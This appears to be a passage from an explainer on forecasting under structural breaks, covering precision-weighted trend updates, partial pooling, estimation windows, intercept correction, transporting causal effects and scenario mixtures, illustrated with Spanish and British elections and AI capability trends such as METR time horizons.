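A regression that combines polls and fundamentals can fail even when the polls are accurate. In Spain's 2015 election, Podemos and Ciudadanos, which had held no seats in the previous parliament, won 109 of 350. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2016) tested a regression, similar to a synthetic model, that predicted a party's vote from its previous share, economic growth and the average poll. It predicted 60.7 percent for the opposition Socialists, who won 22.0 percent, while a simple average of the polls missed by about a point.

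The polls already reflected the new parties. But the regression had four coefficients, apparently estimated from only five elections, none of which had included such strong newcomers. An equal-weighted average is safer here because it has no coefficients to estimate, and its error can't be larger than its worst component's.

### Updating an AI trend

In AI forecasting, the equivalent of adding polls is updating a trend with new measurements. How far the forecast should move depends on how precise the trend and the new measurements are.

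Take METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95 percent interval ran from about 5 to 66. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. If horizons double every seven months, the trend predicts 6.4 hours for the newer model. The measurement is 0.9 doublings above that, with a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. Suppose the trend's prediction has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. The measurement should then get a weight of

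0.5² / (0.5² + 0.9²) = 0.24

which raises the estimate from 6.4 to 7.4 hours. A forecaster who thinks the trend may have broken should give it a larger standard error. With 1 doubling instead of 0.5, the weight on the measurement rises to 0.55 and the estimate to 9 hours.

Cotra made a much larger revision to her forecast for the end of 2026, raising it from 24 hours to more than 100. She noted that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Compared with GPT-6 Astra's roughly 40 hours in November, her first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her revision was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a forecaster can overreact to a real acceleration.

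### Partial pooling

A forecaster with a little data on each of several countries could fit a separate equation to each country or one equation to all of them. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. Each country has its own slope, but the method pulls that slope toward the average, and pulls harder when the country's own estimate is imprecise:

pooled slope = average + w × (own slope − average)

w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

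The spread is the standard deviation of the true slopes across countries. To illustrate, we can take three of the effects of economic growth that Nadeau and colleagues estimated and assume an average effect of 0.4 and a spread of 0.3.

| Country | Own slope | Standard error (approximate) | Weight on own slope | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Australia | −0.08 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
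| Canada | −0.34 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Canada's estimate moves the most because its own data provide so little information. For a country with no data, the forecaster would use a slope of 0.4 and expect the true value to lie between about −0.2 and 1.0.

Garcia Montalvo and colleagues used this approach for Spain's provinces, some of which had few survey respondents. Their model estimated how province, age, education and other characteristics affected voting, then used census data to calculate the vote in each province. When combined with national polls, the model missed the governing People's Party's total by 2 seats and the Socialists' by 15. The synthetic-style regression missed the same totals by 17 and 48 seats. Some of the improvement came from a better forecast of the national vote rather than from pooling.

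The right amount of pooling is hard to find. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues found that their survey data still exaggerated the differences between provinces. Pulling the forecasts closer to each party's national average would have helped, but the amount of exaggeration varied between surveys.

Partial pooling also treats every country as a variation on a common pattern, so it misjudges real exceptions. If Canada's true slope were −0.34, its pooled slope would have the wrong sign. For AI companies, the spread is hard to estimate because only a few are at the frontier. Pooling also gives little protection from a break that affects them all, as reasoning models did within months.

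### How much old data to keep

Using only data from after a break avoids bias from the old regime, but the smaller sample makes the estimates noisier. Suppose the government's average vote in the invented country falls by half a point, and four elections follow with average growth. The errors still have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the forecaster estimates the new average from those four results alone, the expected squared error is 1/4, or 0.25. Adding the four results from before the break cuts the variance to 1/8 but makes the estimate 0.25 points too high on average. The expected squared error is then 0.25² + 0.125, or about 0.19, so the old data help. If the vote had fallen by 5 points instead, adding the old results would raise the expected squared error to about 6.4.

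Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out when it is worthwhile to use data from before a break. Those data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the later data are noisier than the earlier data.

A forecaster rarely knows the date or size of the break. One option is to estimate the date and discard the earlier data. Another is *cross-validation*, in which the forecaster sets aside the most recent data, fits the equation to the rest from many different starting dates, and keeps the starting date whose equation best predicts the data set aside. A third is to average the forecasts from all the starting dates.

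Pesaran and Timmermann compared these options in simulations with 100 to 200 observations. Averaging worked well for small breaks, which are hard to date. When a small break came after observation 25 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 16. For large breaks, estimating the date and using only later data generally worked well. When there was no break, using all the data worked best, and averaging or cross-validation without an estimated date raised the squared error by 2 or 3 percent.

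Election and AI forecasters have far fewer observations. Epoch's line for reasoning models uses only 13, but the trend steepened so much that dropping the older models is still reasonable. However, Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no new break occurs when the forecast begins, and forecasters can't protect against such a break by choosing which past data to use.

### Correcting for the latest error

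Clements and Hendry's remedy for a shift in level is *intercept correction*, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the model predicted 50 percent and the government got 45, the forecaster subtracts 5 points next time. This removes the bias if the 5-point drop lasts, but creates a new 5-point error if the result was a one-off.

The correction adds noise even when nothing has changed, because the latest error is partly random. If the errors have a variance of σ² and the level has shifted by d, the expected squared errors are

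without correction: d² + σ²

with correction: 2σ²

Intercept correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than σ, the standard deviation of the errors. For British economic growth from 2008 to 2011, it cut the typical error of a simple model from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points. For British unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where the level did not clearly shift, it raised the typical error of another model from 0.9 to 1.1 points.

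Intercept correction also leaves a wrong slope unchanged. Suppose a forecaster restarts OpenAI's old loss trend from the latest model but keeps the old slope, a fall of 0.022 a year. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the forecast will be off by 0.134 after one year. To correct the slope, the forecaster needs the losses of several new models.

### Conditions for carrying a result over

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers can apply a causal effect found in one population to another. They note that researchers more often list what could go wrong, since "threats are safer to cite than assumptions."

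In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can use a *transport formula*:

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of that age in New York)

Suppose the treatment helps 10 percent of younger people and 30 percent of older people. If 30 percent of people in Los Angeles are older, it helps 16 percent of everyone there. If 60 percent of New Yorkers are older, it will help 22 percent of all New Yorkers.

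To check whether such a formula is valid, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the two places. In this example they would mark age but not the outcome, because they assume that people of the same age respond alike in both places.

Researchers cannot tell from the data alone where the marks belong. Suppose they had recorded language skill, which varies with age, instead of age. New Yorkers' skills could differ because New Yorkers are older, which calls for an adjustment, or because they learn languages at a different age, which does not. The data could look the same either way. If every part of the diagram may differ, no findings carry over, and researchers have to rely on data from New York.

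An election forecaster could use the same reasoning to carry a model from a country with mostly single-party governments to one with mostly coalitions. If growth has the same effect under each type of government in both countries, the forecaster can reweight the two effects. If the effect also depends on trade, as Duch and Stevenson argue, the forecaster must adjust for trade too. Most election equations are estimated from observational data rather than experiments, so the forecaster must also assume that they measure the effect of growth correctly.

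For AI, the method helps explain why older data could not predict the slope after September 2024. Reasoning models changed how developers turn compute into capability, so reweighting data from earlier models would not have revealed the new relationship between the two.

### Testing on a regime left out of the data

The usual out-of-sample test removes individual observations and predicts them from the rest. A harder test removes a whole country or era. In the invented country whose slope fell halfway through the period, removing the second half raised the error in good years from 1.5 points to 3. The larger error matters more to a forecaster facing a possible break.

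The six-country study gives a rough idea of what such a test would find. If Australia were left out, the average growth effect in the other five countries would be 0.43, while Australia's estimate is −0.08. At 2 percent growth, using the wrong slope would put the forecast off by about 1 point. Using Britain's level instead of Australia's would put it off by 7 points, so a forecaster would gain more from a good estimate of the level than of the slope.

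For AI, the ECI trend line fitted to models from before reasoning was 18 points too low by June 2026. Epoch's current 90 percent interval has a margin of about 5 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the miss built up over nearly two years and the interval is for a forecast about six months ahead. Still, the interval is clearly too narrow to cover another break of that size.

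This kind of test is limited because there are so few regimes. There are many AI models but perhaps only one clear break in the main capability trends, so the test gives about one independent result. A method that handles the arrival of reasoning models well may do badly if the next break comes from a shortage of chips.

### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who cannot predict an input can make a separate forecast for each value it might take. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, for example, the time horizon grows 16-fold over 28 months if compute keeps growing at its old rate and 4-fold if that rate halves. Readers who disagree about future spending can still use the forecast.

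Later results can test only the forecast whose condition came true. The state-level model that made separate forecasts for Biden and Harris in 2024 underestimated Harris by 29 electoral votes, but its Biden forecast can't be tested because he withdrew.

A conditional forecast also needs to specify whether its condition is observed or imposed. Pearl and Bareinboim distinguish observing that a variable has some value from intervening to set it, which they write as do(x). If compute growth halves because investors are disappointed with recent models, progress may already have slowed for other reasons. A forecaster should then expect less progress than if a law had halved compute growth in a healthy industry.

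To forecast what happens under a new law, the forecaster needs to know the effect of intervening. The Lucas critique still applies, since the law might change the old relation between compute and progress.

### Giving a break a probability

The forecaster turns conditional forecasts into a single forecast by giving each scenario a probability. In an invented example, a quantity has been doubling every four months, and the forecaster wants to know how much it will grow over the next year.

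| Scenario | Probability | Doubling time | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Slowdown | 15% | 12 months | 2-fold |
| Acceleration | 15% | 2 months | 64-fold |

The median is still 8-fold, because there is a 15 percent chance of less growth and a 15 percent chance of more. The mean is

0.70 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 64 = 15.5

An 80 percent interval leaves out 10 percent at each end, so it runs from 2-fold to 64-fold. The old trend, with no allowance for a break, would have given 8-fold.

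The chance of a break affects the mean but hardly changes the median. If the forecaster gives a slowdown a 25 percent chance and an acceleration a 5 percent chance, the median stays at 8, but the mean falls to 9.3. Swapping those probabilities raises the mean to 21.7. A forecaster who reports only the mean is therefore mostly reporting a judgment about the acceleration.

The 80 percent interval can change abruptly when the chance of a break changes. If each kind of break had a 9 percent chance instead of 15, both ends of the interval would be 8, excluding both breaks. A realistic forecast would also allow for ordinary errors within each scenario, which would make the change more gradual. The forecast also depends on when the break comes; if it came after six months instead of at once, the slowdown would give 4-fold growth and the acceleration about 23-fold, and the mean would fall to 9.6.

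A mixture like this accounts for a different kind of uncertainty than Lauderdale and Linzer's wide election intervals, which allow for uncertainty about the coefficients and the choice of model fitted to past data. A forecaster may need to include both kinds of uncertainty.

### Where the probabilities could come from

The frequency of past breaks is the obvious basis for estimating the yearly chance of another, but METR's series has only one clear break, which is compatible with a yearly chance from under 1 percent to about 50 percent. The 30 percent in the invented example is within that range, but so is almost any other figure a forecaster might choose.

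Other series offer more cases, but a forecaster has to decide which ones are relevant. The British election model had one extreme miss in 18 elections, or about 6 percent. The 2024 forecast that used a dummy variable for 2019 left out the risk of another such miss. Records of other technologies are longer, but they tend to leave out technologies that failed.

Known causes of a break can give better guidance than the frequency of past breaks. Epoch expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, and the latest chip rule has a published deadline. A forecaster can use such dates to raise the probability of a break in a particular year. This does not help with breaks that outsiders cannot see coming, like OpenAI's in 2026.

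The remaining source is expert judgment. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after the result for Claude Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. One outcome can barely test such a forecast. If full automation does not happen, a forecaster who said 10 percent will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance, and one who said 1 percent will have given it 99 percent, so the evidence would favor the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

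The size of a break is at least as uncertain as its probability. The trend in METR's time horizon became a little under twice as steep, while the trend in OpenAI's loss became about seven times as steep. If forecasters publish their scenarios, with the probability and assumed growth of each, readers can substitute their own numbers. For example, a reader who thinks an acceleration would bring a doubling time of three months instead of two can replace the growth factor of 64 with 16, which lowers the mean from 15.5 to 8.3.
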